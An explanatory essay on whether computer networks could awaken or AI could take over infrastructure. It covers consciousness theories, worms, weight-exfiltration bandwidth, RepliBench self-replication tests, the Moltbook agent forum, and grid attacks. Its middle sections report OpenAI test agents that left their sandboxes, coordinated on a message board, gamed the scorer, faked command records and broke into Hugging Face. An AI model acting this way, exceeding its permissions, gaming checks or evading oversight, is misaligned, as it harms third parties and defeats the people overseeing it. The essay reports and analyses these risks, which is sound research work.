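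IIT allows for a kind of sudden awakening. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if one could weaken them gradually, at some point a tiny further change would split one conscious mind into two. Gradually strengthening the connection would reverse this, merging the two minds into one all at once. This is the nearest thing in the scientific literature to Clarke's plot. But the link would have to become so strong that the joined system was more integrated than either half, and a telephone cable between two cities is far too weak for that.

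The theory is even less favourable to digital hardware. Each transistor exchanges signals with only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that a computer would divide into many tiny systems with hardly any Φ. Under the theory, the software it runs makes no difference. They compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space and time around the computer that runs it. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) applies the same reasoning to the way present-day machines are wired, but adds that a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural one.

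*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the position of integrated information theory (IIT) as a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism. Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on what a system does and how it processes information, not on its physical machinery, so digital hardware as such is no barrier to having one. IIT is incompatible with this view because two systems can do exactly the same thing and have different amounts of Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reproduces an example of three small systems that carry out the same function, two of which have different causal structures and different values of Φ.

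IIT is far from settled. Nobody can calculate Φ for anything as large as a brain, let alone the internet, and the theory implies that a light sensor with a memory element has a trace of experience, which many people find hard to accept. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* disputes the best evidence for IIT, arguing that the theory fails to explain why the cerebellum isn't conscious. Under IIT, a conscious system can't overlap with another, but the cortex has links to nearly every region of the brain, so it is unclear how the modules of the cerebellum could count as separate. People who have lost their cerebellum are still conscious, whichever theory explains it.

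The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes an opposing argument in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2012). He sees no principled reason to deny that a being with parts scattered across a continent is one thing, provided information flows between them. The United States fits that description, so he argues that if consciousness is a matter of physical organisation, the country is at least a candidate for having it. Anyone who finds this absurd needs to name a condition that brains meet and countries don't. IIT's exclusion postulate provides one, but anyone who rejects IIT needs another.

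None of this gives the threshold premise much support. Under IIT, a network of ordinary computers has the wrong physical structure for a mind. For a functionalist, the network might have a mind if it processed information in the right way, but connecting computers doesn't determine how they process information. Sejnowski is more sympathetic than most to the comparison between the internet and the brain, but he notes in *The net is evolving a structure not unlike the human brain* that the internet answers only the questions people think to ask it.

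### The problem of distance

Signal delays would also slow a mind that spanned the planet. A round trip between continents takes about 0.1 seconds, partly because light in a glass fibre travels at only two thirds of its speed in empty space. If a thought needed 100 such exchanges, each depending on the answer to the last, it would take 10 seconds. In experiments that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe and colleagues published in 1996, people looked at briefly flashed photographs, and their brain activity distinguished those with an animal from those without one in about 0.15 seconds. The planetary mind would need nearly seventy times as long for its 100 exchanges.

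Clarke's network would be slower still. A signal travels about 72,000 kilometres up to a geostationary satellite and back down, which takes almost a quarter of a second. At that speed, 100 exchanges of a signal and a reply would take about 48 seconds, so a newborn brain built on this network could hardly cry out as soon as it was hurt.

A planetary mind could exist despite the delay. Vinge mentions the far-fetched possibility of an artificial being that is as capable as a person but thinks slowly. A sensible design would also do most of the work locally and send only the results over long distances. But the more thinking happens locally, the less reason there is to call the whole network one mind.

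The limit disappears if the machines are close together. Within one building, a message and its reply can take a few millionths of a second, so 100 exchanges take less than a thousandth of a second, far less time than a glance at a photograph. This is one reason companies train large AI models on thousands of chips in the same data centre. Someone who wanted a fast artificial mind would do better with a single large building than with all the world's telephones, although the story would be less frightening because people could find the building.

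### Vinge's awakening and Bostrom's reply

Vinge's essay is probably the best-known serious statement that a network might wake up, though he claimed less in it than people often remember. He listed four ways technology might produce an intelligence greater than a human one. One was that "large computer networks (and their associated users)" might wake up as a superhumanly intelligent entity. The others were a computer built to be intelligent, a very close link between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected such an intelligence by 2030 at the latest, and would have been surprised to see it before 2005.

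Vinge counted users as part of the network, so it contains millions of people who can already think. He filed its growth under "intelligence amplification", which means technology that makes people more capable. His example was Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, where administrators around the world pooled their advice on how to keep computers running. He thought the computers of the day might break down under their own complexity without this help, and he expected this use of the internet to progress faster than anything else on his list. None of this requires switches to become conscious. He also hedged his description of a sudden awakening, writing that it "may seem" as if our artifacts had wakened.

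In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an objection to the idea that connection alone can produce a mind: machine intelligence is so hard to engineer that it would be incredible if it arose by itself. He then described a version he thought more plausible, in which many people improve the internet over many years with better search, better ways of representing information, more capable software agents, and better rules for how those agents interact. These improvements eventually provide the basis for a more unified intelligence on the Web.

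Bostrom kept the older story's suddenness but largely dropped the idea that the mind would arise by accident. He suggested that once the network had all the computing power and other resources it needed, a single missing ingredient might be enough to make it suddenly superintelligent. But he also noted that by this point the path would have merged with ordinary AI research, because the missing ingredient would be a piece of software that somebody or something had worked out.

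### Ability without awareness

The question so far has mostly been whether a network could be conscious, but a takeover would depend on what the network could do. According to an article in Scientific American, intelligence and consciousness are separate, and the attention to machine intelligence obscures the question of whether being such a machine would feel like anything. A program that could plan, persuade people and break into computers would be just as dangerous without consciousness, and a conscious network with none of these abilities would be harmless. Tononi and Koch say that a machine could even match human behaviour completely and experience next to nothing.

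Today's AI systems get their abilities from training. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a network of simple artificial neurons with adjustable connection strengths. During training, software has the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous number of passages and slightly adjusts the strengths after each error. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and complete tasks.

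OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, allows a fairly direct test of whether connection is enough. It had 175 billion adjustable connection strengths. The day before training started, it had the same number, in the same layout and on the same type of hardware, but could only have produced gibberish. All its useful abilities came from training, which adjusted those strengths. This test can't settle anything about consciousness, but it does show that an untrained network lacks the abilities that newborn networks in the stories usually have straight away.

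Size does matter once a system is trained. Larger models trained on more text generally perform better, so there is some truth in the idea that quantity turns into ability. In 2022 the researcher Jason Wei and colleagues reported a result that sounded even closer to the threshold premise. On certain tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, small models scored close to zero, but scores rose steeply beyond a certain model size. Wei and colleagues called these "emergent abilities" and noted that nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models' results.

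Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from how the models were scored. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^5.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
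|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The model improves steadily from one row to the next, but on the all-or-nothing test it seems to go from failing to competent. When the three researchers gave partial credit instead, most of the jumps became smooth curves. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

Some tasks are all or nothing. A password with one wrong character opens no account, and a nearly correct sum is no use to someone who needs the exact answer. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some thresholds remained even under smoother scoring when they compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. Some sudden changes in what a model can usefully do seem to be real, while many of the reported ones seem to have depended on the choice of test. Either way, these are gains on particular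 tasks by models that people had trained at great expense, and nobody in the dispute was proposing that an untrained network might develop a mind.

### Intelligence from many agents

The closest thing to a technical successor of the waking-up story is *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork AGI", spread across a network of AI agents, none of which has general intelligence by itself. They define AGI as a system able to perform any task that people routinely perform. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system from a single developer, who can test it before release.

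In one example from researchers, a group of AI agents produces a report on a company's finances. One agent divides up the job. It asks a second agent to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write and run code that looks for trends, and then it combines the results. The group can do financial analysis although no single agent can. With enough specialists, and a standard way for them to find and hire each other, the group might eventually be able to do everything people do. The researchers compare the group to a corporation, which can carry out projects that no employee could alone.

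Cost could drive this development. The most powerful model is expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper, narrower agents, and a market forms among them. Common protocols, or shared rules for how agents exchange requests and use tools, make the agents easier to connect. As long as connecting them remains costly, the network stays sparse. If connecting them became nearly free, the network could become dense very quickly, perhaps before anyone had built safety measures for it.

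Much of this recalls Clarke, though the proposal doesn't use the threshold premise. Tomašev and colleagues think the change might be gradual, or might come suddenly when someone introduces a better program for distributing tasks, and they don't rule out a patchwork AGI with no central coordinator. They also worry that people might not notice it immediately, since nobody routinely tests a whole market of agents the way they test a single new model. The agents are already capable because of their training, and they combine different skills, whereas connecting more telephone switches adds no new skills. The network doesn't need to be conscious. It doesn't need to be entirely artificial either, since the agents might hire people for narrow jobs that need a body or rare expertise.

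To recognise a patchwork AGI, the researchers suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily and keep working together. They wrote about future networks and did not claim that a patchwork AGI already existed.

A month later, a large network of agents did appear. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote while people look on. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, said his own AI assistant had written all the code. Within days, screenshots spread worldwide showing agents that seemed to notice humans were watching and proposed moving to private channels. Elon Musk called it the very early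 stages of the singularity. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was just as impressed at first, but soon called the site "a dumpster fire".

Nothing quite like Moltbook had existed at that scale. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) names research simulations as the site's closest forerunners. In one, from 2023, researchers watched social behaviour develop among 25 agents in a virtual town. By the time Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, the site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts only about 185,000 active ones, which produced more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

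There is no single reliable answer to how much of this activity people directed. According to TechRadar, CNBC reported that people seemed to direct each interaction explicitly and shape the content through their prompts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites an analysis of the site's first three days, which concluded that nobody could clearly separate human writing from machine writing there. It also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI. Stewart traced several of the most famous screenshots and found that some led back to people's marketing accounts, while others showed posts that had never been on the site. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that a researcher named Li used the timing of posts to separate accounts under human influence from those acting by themselves, and found that people had started many of the viral episodes.

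The posts that looked most like an awakening are the least likely to be the agents' own. Even a post that no person had requested would be poor evidence of an awakening, because the models behind these agents had learned from human writing, including science fiction. The programmer Simon Willison thought the agents were simply replaying such stories.

The ordinary activity is more informative. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* compares it with human forums and finds many of the same statistical patterns in how activity is distributed and how discussions branch, as well as some distinctive ones. *MoltNet* also finds both similarities and differences between the agents' social behaviour and people's. A crowd of agents can therefore produce regular collective behaviour that nobody planned, which is emergence in the modest sense that a traffic jam is emergent. Software trained on human conversation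 should perhaps be expected to show similar patterns.

Tomašev and colleagues asked for something much harder, a group that regularly solves problems none of its members could solve alone. Moltbook brought together programs like the wandering Web objects Berners-Lee had described, but their patterns of posting and voting don't show that ability, and a discussion site gives its members little reason to work on such problems together. Agents with a shared task can do far more together, as the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face showed.

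Moltbook also showed how hard it would be to recognise a collective intelligence if one arose. Four days after the launch, journalists reported that a badly configured database had exposed the site's entire back end, and a security specialist explained that anyone could take an agent's credentials and post in its name. Tomašev and colleagues had proposed giving every agent an unforgeable identity tied to a legally responsible owner. Without such identities, an investigator who saw thousands of agents apparently acting together would first have to check whether they were agents.

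## Programs that spread and cannot be located

Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* gives the most technically detailed account among the stories about programs that spread from machine to machine. Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes a program to gain full control of the university's mainframe, a large computer that many people share. The program follows any telecommunications link it finds, tries to break into the computer at the other end, and records its failures to improve later attempts. Wherever it succeeds, it leaves a copy of itself with everything it has learned. P-1, which stands for "Privileged One" according to Kirkus Reviews (1977), takes over 114 systems on its first day. Gregory tries to destroy it before anyone traces it to him, and when it stops answering, he assumes it is dead.

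P-1 survives mostly by faking records. Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (2018) explains that the program has the same powers as each computer's own operating system, so it can falsify usage reports and turn off the blinking lights on the cabinet. It hides the cost of its long-distance calls inside the banks' computers, and it leaves a machine if anyone there seems suspicious. It also limits how much of a machine it uses. In a passage quoted in a reader's review, *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014), it occupies 18 of one installation's 48 megabytes without slowing the computer. Because it has copies everywhere, it can survive the loss of many machines.

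Three years later the program has spread to some 20,000 mainframes and speaks fluent English. It tells Gregory that his instructions to look for more memory and avoid detection were close enough to hunger and fear to start a mind, once it had enough storage.

P-1 dislikes being spread across thousands of computers. It has to keep doing their ordinary work so that nobody notices it, and power cuts and suspicious operators remain a threat. So it enlists Gregory to build a new kind of memory large enough to hold all of it, and it moves into a guarded government computer centre. This gives it a location, which soldiers attack. In the last scene, months after the building has blown up, a terminal at Waterloo answers Gregory's widow, because P-1 has survived through its copies on other computers.

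In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), hackers meet in a shared virtual world under false names. One of them, the Mailman, never appears there in person and answers messages only after long delays, so some of the others wonder whether he is an invader from space. He is a security program that US government researchers abandoned in the network years earlier, and it has been growing ever since. It delays its answers to hide that it can't imitate a person at the speed of conversation. The program is scattered across the network, but it stays hidden mainly because everyone is looking for a person.

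*Valentina: Soul in Sapphire* (1984), by Joseph H. Delaney and Marc Stiegler, is about a program with less reason to hide. A shy student, Celeste Hackett, creates Valentina, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Delaney, Joseph H* describes the program's efforts to gain memory space in networked mainframes across the world and to prove her selfhood. These aims conflict, because she can't be recognised as a person while she stays hidden. In the synopsis from Worlds Without End's *Valentina*, she is threatened by an unscrupulous lawyer and two computer experts hired to destroy her. Spare copies of herself would help against the experts but not against the lawyer. Delaney was a lawyer, which may be why the book takes that threat seriously.

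Gibson's *Neuromancer* reverses the plot of Ryan's novel, in which P-1 spreads first and then looks for a home. Wintermute, an AI owned by a rich family, starts on hardware in Berne and later escapes it. A special police force exists to stop any AI from making itself more intelligent. Wintermute can't remove its own restraints, so it recruits a team of criminals and hides behind a damaged ex-soldier who gives them their orders. After they join it to a second AI, whose hardware is in Rio, the combined mind tells the hacker Case that it is now the matrix, meaning the whole of cyberspace. Gibson never explains what hardware the new mind runs on.

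### Real worms

The first program known to have travelled around a network by itself was Creeper, which Bob Thomas wrote in 1971 at BBN, the company that had built ARPANET's switching equipment. It moved between computers of a single type and printed "I'm the creeper, catch me if you can". ARPANET then had about two dozen computers, so Palo Alto Networks' reviewer exaggerates in saying that Creeper spread like wildfire. The first version also left no copies behind as it moved. A colleague made a version that did, and wrote another program to find and remove it.

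John Shoch and Jon Hupp's experimental worm at Xerox had more in common with P-1. It looked for idle machines in the building and divided a computation among them. Shoch and Hupp hoped that such programs would find lost information in a network or detect faults. The Christian Science Monitor's *The worm that invades computers* reported on their work in 1981. Its writer saw little danger of the worm escaping but thought the same technique could be used for spying and other mischief. Shoch and Hupp later described leaving a small worm running overnight and returning to find dozens of machines dead. The worm crashed any machine they restarted. They stopped every copy at once with an emergency command they had built in, but when Gregory tries something similar on P-1, it fails.

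The Morris worm came closest to an uncontrolled spread. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988. It got into computers through flaws in common software, by guessing passwords, and by using connections between machines that trusted one another. It was supposed to check whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris had programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven, in case an administrator faked the answer. Copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?*, a Los Angeles Times article about a possible link with John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*, gave the number of affected computers as 6,000, an often-repeated figure that began as a rough estimate.

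None of these programs could learn. The Morris worm tried the same few methods on every machine it met, and it ran on only two types of computer. Once programmers at a few universities had analyzed its code, they could tell everyone else how to block it, and the worm could not change its methods in response. It used the machines it took only to reach more machines. Larry Sheldon, who knew one mainframe operating system well, recalled in *Fiction->History* (2015) that he had found Ryan's novel too far-fetched when it came out. He now thinks of P-1 as a "Morris-class" worm, which fits how P-1 spreads but leaves out its intelligence.

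The worms' one advantage over a modern AI model was their tiny size. A copy took almost no time to send, and any compatible computer could run it.

### Copying a large model

A present-day AI model consists mainly of its parameters, the connection strengths set during training. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a network link that carries one gigabit (one billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

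Uploading a terabyte over a home connection at 20 megabits per second would take more than four and a half days. Inside a data centre, a 100-gigabit link would do it in 80 seconds. Copying is therefore feasible for a patient thief, but too slow for scenes in which a mind escapes down a wire as soldiers break in. A company can also watch for a transfer that large. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had started limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its models, partly for this reason.

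Once copied, the model needs its parameters in fast memory close to the processors to answer at a useful speed. Nvidia's H200, a specialised data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of such memory, so this model would fill eight of them. An ordinary home computer with 16 gigabytes could hold less than a fiftieth of it.

A model split across home computers would run slowly. It would take 63 of them just to hold the parameters, with no room for anything else. The model produces text one fragment at a time, and each fragment would have to pass through all 63 machines in order. If each step over the internet took 20 milliseconds, one fragment would take about 1.3 seconds, not counting any calculation. An agent working on a hard problem may produce 100,000 fragments of reasoning, which would take about 35 hours if all the computers stayed on. The Mailman, who replies late, is a better guess at what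 such a mind would be like than anything in the other three books.

P-1 is small by comparison. The memory it controls in those 20,000 mainframes totals 5.8 gigabytes, less than many phones have now. Donald Byrd complained in the magazine *BYTE* in 1981 that this was far too little for an intelligent program, and suggested that Ryan should have set the book in the 1990s, which now also looks too early.

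These figures count against stories in which every phone holds a full copy of a powerful mind, and against the film version of Skynet that has no central machine. They don't rule out every kind of spread. Smaller, less capable models run on a good laptop. A large model can also stay where it is and send out programs no bigger than a computer worm that report back to it. It could also move from one data centre to another, using rented or stolen computing power.

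A data centre can be traced through its owner, address and electricity bill, but one extra server inside it is easy to miss. A server with eight AI chips draws about ten kilowatts at full load, roughly what eight American homes use on average, which would stand out in a garage but not in a building with ten thousand such servers. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, argued in 2024 that a rogue AI could run on many small hidden clusters and pay for them through fraud, and that the authorities would struggle to find them all. This is a more serious version of the idea than a mind in every phone. It depends on the AI being able to get the money, rent the machines and keep everything running, and researchers have tried to measure those abilities.

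### Tests of self-replication

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication. Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues split self-replication into four jobs: getting money and computing power, copying the model out of its developer's systems, starting the copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. They wrote 20 families of tasks and tested five leading models on them. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the families, or on 9 if only the hardest version of each task counts. Models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread, and get a model's parameters past simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks that some companies require and setting up copies that would keep working unattended.

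A model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts would score slightly above 50% here, because one success in ten attempts is enough to pass. The test doesn't penalize the other nine failures, but in a real attempt the first failure might alert security staff.

Success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Its tests used simplified environments, and a model that can do each job separately may fail to do all four in a row. If each job had an independent 60% chance of success, a model would complete all four only 13% of the time.

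In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai made a much bolder claim, that two models had already crossed the "self-replicating red line". Meta's model made a working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90%. But the researchers had told the models to replicate, and had given them tools and access to their own files on a computer that could run them. Anyone could already download both models for free. The result shows that a model can install a copy of itself, which is the easiest of the four jobs.

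These results are all for models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what late-2026 models can do. The best evidence about newer models came from an accident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them and hadn't told them to attack anyone outside the test.

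The two main accounts, both published on 26 August, are an incident report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who were working for METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

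The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into software through a particular weakness. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that restrict its public products to find out the most its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. Greenblatt (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

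The sandboxes shared an internal server from which agents could fetch software. In May an agent in an earlier training run couldn't get a file and left a note on that server, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced odd network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it found and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these events as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a quicker response.

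The next evening an agent with a task it couldn't solve started a new message board on the server. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They developed words for claiming a job and telling others to stop. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to try risky experiments for the benefit of the rest.

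ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved and that may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret code that counts as proof of success on any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the code, so they tried to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, since the agents expected to find information there about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report puts more weight on a search for the answers themselves. Both motives appear in the transcripts, but fooling the scorer was apparently more common. OpenAI had never switched on the check of how agents got the codes, so the ones they already had would have passed.

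On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next day agents discovered how to upload a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private data and then run the agents' commands. Hundreds of agents left their tasks to join the attack, which involved about 700 in all. In under 13 hours they went from having access to one part of the system to having administrator-level control of several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets and downloaded four private collections of source code. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

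In the transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, reasoning that it would help the other agents. One declined because it judged the activity malicious. This doesn't fit Fortune's (2026) report, at the end of July, that the AI hadn't known it was hacking. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the AI "wasn't trying to break things", which may be right.

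### Finding and stopping the agents

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July. Three days later, it disclosed the attack and said that an autonomous AI agent was responsible. It didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer.

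Two days later an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were breaking into the company's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' stored files. They called Hugging Face on 20 July, and the two companies realised they were dealing with the same attack.

OpenAI stopped the test that day, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 places on the server where they had exchanged messages. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything using models from the research model's family and secured the parameters. It found one more version still running on 29 July.

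The METR investigators' account has limits. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential details, though the investigators say that any important removals are marked in the text. They couldn't question the research model. They also had far more material than three people could read, so they relied on AI to analyse it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The message counts are probably reliable, but the account of motives is somewhat less so.

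An ordinary customer's agent would probably be much less likely to behave like this. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack the company's infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its public products. But according to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents of AI agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

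### P-1 and the agents

Ryan's novel anticipates some of this. P-1 passes on what it has learned to each new copy, and the message board likewise let new agents start from everything the others had found out. The board also outlasted the agents. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, and the attack lost momentum, but on 19 July agents from a different model found a key and some code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the server. The novel ends similarly, with a terminal that starts typing.

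Like P-1, the agents falsified records. They developed a way to run one command while appearing to have run another, and at least 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of it. P-1 falsifies records to hide from human operators, but the agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare signs of an attempt to deceive people.

The biggest difference is that what spread was a short control program, about the size of a computer worm. The agents put it on Hugging Face's machines, where it fetched new commands every five seconds, while the models that wrote the commands ran on OpenAI's hardware. For a week nobody knew where the attack was coming from, because neither company had all the information. Once they shared what they knew, they had an owner to contact and machines to turn off.

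P-1 also wants above all to stay alive, and tells Gregory, "Gregory, I don't want to die." The agents at OpenAI showed little sign of wanting to survive. Several agreed to experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs, and some crashed as a result, after sending the others whatever they had learned about the scorer.

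## What controlling infrastructure means

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could probably have shut down much of the site. Running it would have been harder, because somebody has to keep replacing failed servers, paying the electricity bill and answering customers. Science fiction writers use "control" for both, and for other kinds of power. In their stories, an artificial mind may cause failures, issue commands in place of the operators, threaten destruction, manage affairs with people's consent, or act through people it has paid, deceived or recruited.

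### Causing failures

In Alfred Bester's "Something Up There Likes Me" (1973), Jake Madigan and Florinda Pot prepare a research satellite called OBO at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. One of its booms sticks after launch, and they free it with a jolt of high voltage. Within a week OBO is sending messages unrelated to its mission and is also talking to other satellites, including Soviet ones. When the authorities transmit the self-destruct command, nothing happens to OBO, but every electrical device in a city overloads and starts a huge fire, and a second attempt burns another city.

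Of the five kinds of control, this one needs the least knowledge and no help from people afterwards. OBO doesn't have to know which streets the hospitals are in or how to restore power. It does need access, but Bester never explains how it gets it. A satellite can send radio signals, but a refrigerator in 1973 had no receiver and was connected to other equipment only by the power line. To overload it, OBO would have had to push the line's voltage far out of range, and power companies install protective equipment to prevent that.

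Real failures can still be nearly as sudden as Bester's. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds, after voltages rose too high and power stations disconnected one after another. Nobody had attacked the grid. Restoring power took operators until early the next morning, because they had to start some power stations without outside electricity, reconnect the lines a section at a time, and match supply to demand throughout.

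Breaking a grid is easier than running it because running it requires many things to go right repeatedly. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 adjustments a day and gets each one right 99.9% of the time. The chance of a whole day without a mistake is only 37%. A saboteur might need just a few harmful adjustments, made once. But engineers normally design a grid so that it can lose any single line or generator without a blackout. A saboteur therefore has to cause several failures together, or find one that will set off others.

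Damaging machinery takes more knowledge than interrupting it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing or ransomware. In the few that reached the machinery, the damage depended on how well the attacker understood it. One intruder understood a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer well enough to destroy its compressors by changing the settings. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system because the replacement parts didn't match the originals.

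### Issuing commands in place of the operators

"The War Machines", a 1966 *Doctor Who* serial, is about WOTAN, a computer in London's new Post Office Tower. Its makers are about to link it to other important computers around the world and put it in charge of them. WOTAN decides that the world can't progress with people running it. It hypnotises its designer and then other people, some by telephone, and has them build armed machines in warehouses. The Doctor captures one of these machines and reprograms it to destroy WOTAN, so viewers never see WOTAN run anything through the link.

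To replace the infrastructure's operators, WOTAN would need access to every control system, detailed knowledge of the equipment, and workers for tasks it couldn't do by sending commands. It gets the workers by hypnotizing people, but the writers assume it has the access and the knowledge.

In a real power company, the control room uses software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) to receive readings from substations and send back commands, such as opening a circuit breaker, a very large switch. An intruder who takes over an operator's screen can send the same commands as the operator. But the United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities, with equipment from different makers and decades, so an intruder in one control room controls only a small part of the grid.

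Old equipment can help or hinder an intruder. BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, raises the concern that many industrial control systems date from a time when designers didn't have security in mind. Such a system may obey any command that reaches it. But some old switches have no network connection, so somebody has to turn them by hand.

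Manual switching shortened a blackout caused by a cyberattack in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Attackers, whom Ukraine and the United States have linked to Russia, took over operators' screens at three regional power companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. They had been inside the companies' networks for months, and they damaged equipment so that the control rooms couldn't reconnect the substations. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours, but the control rooms took much longer to recover.

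How well running a grid by hand would work elsewhere depends on the kind of power station and on whether a company still has enough people who know how to do it. In pv magazine's *New simulation platform lets energy operators train against realistic cyberattacks* (2026), Martin Serror of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE explains that operators can cut a conventional power plant off from communication networks more easily than solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. Those three need constant digital coordination, and their makers often maintain them remotely. A grid with more of them is probably harder to run by hand.

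Physical limits also protect a grid, whoever is sending the commands. A large steam-driven power station that has gone cold takes hours to start. Protective relays, which sense electrical faults and trip breakers, act within a fraction of a second without a command from the control room. They limit the harm a bad command can do, unless the intruder also gains control of the relays.

Defenders also practise for this. NATO's cyber defence centre holds an exercise in Estonia called Locked Shields. Computer Weekly reports that for the 2026 exercise, the Sans Institute, a security training body, built a working power generation system with real equipment. Sixteen teams had to protect it under live attack.

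### Threatening destruction

Colossus runs very little infrastructure itself. In the 1970 film of Jones's novel, the American and Soviet governments cut the link between Colossus and its Soviet counterpart, and each machine launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link too late to save a Soviet oil complex and a nearby town. After that, people mostly obey the machines.

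Because Colossus can threaten people, it doesn't have to learn how to run a power station. Engineers who already know how will do it on Colossus's orders. It does need permanent access to a weapon, a way to check that people obey, and obedience from nearly everyone. In Jones's story, the United States provides the access at the start by giving Colossus control of its missiles and sealing it inside a mountain with its own power supply. In reality, American missile officers have to turn keys before a missile launches, so the government would first have to remove the officers from the process.

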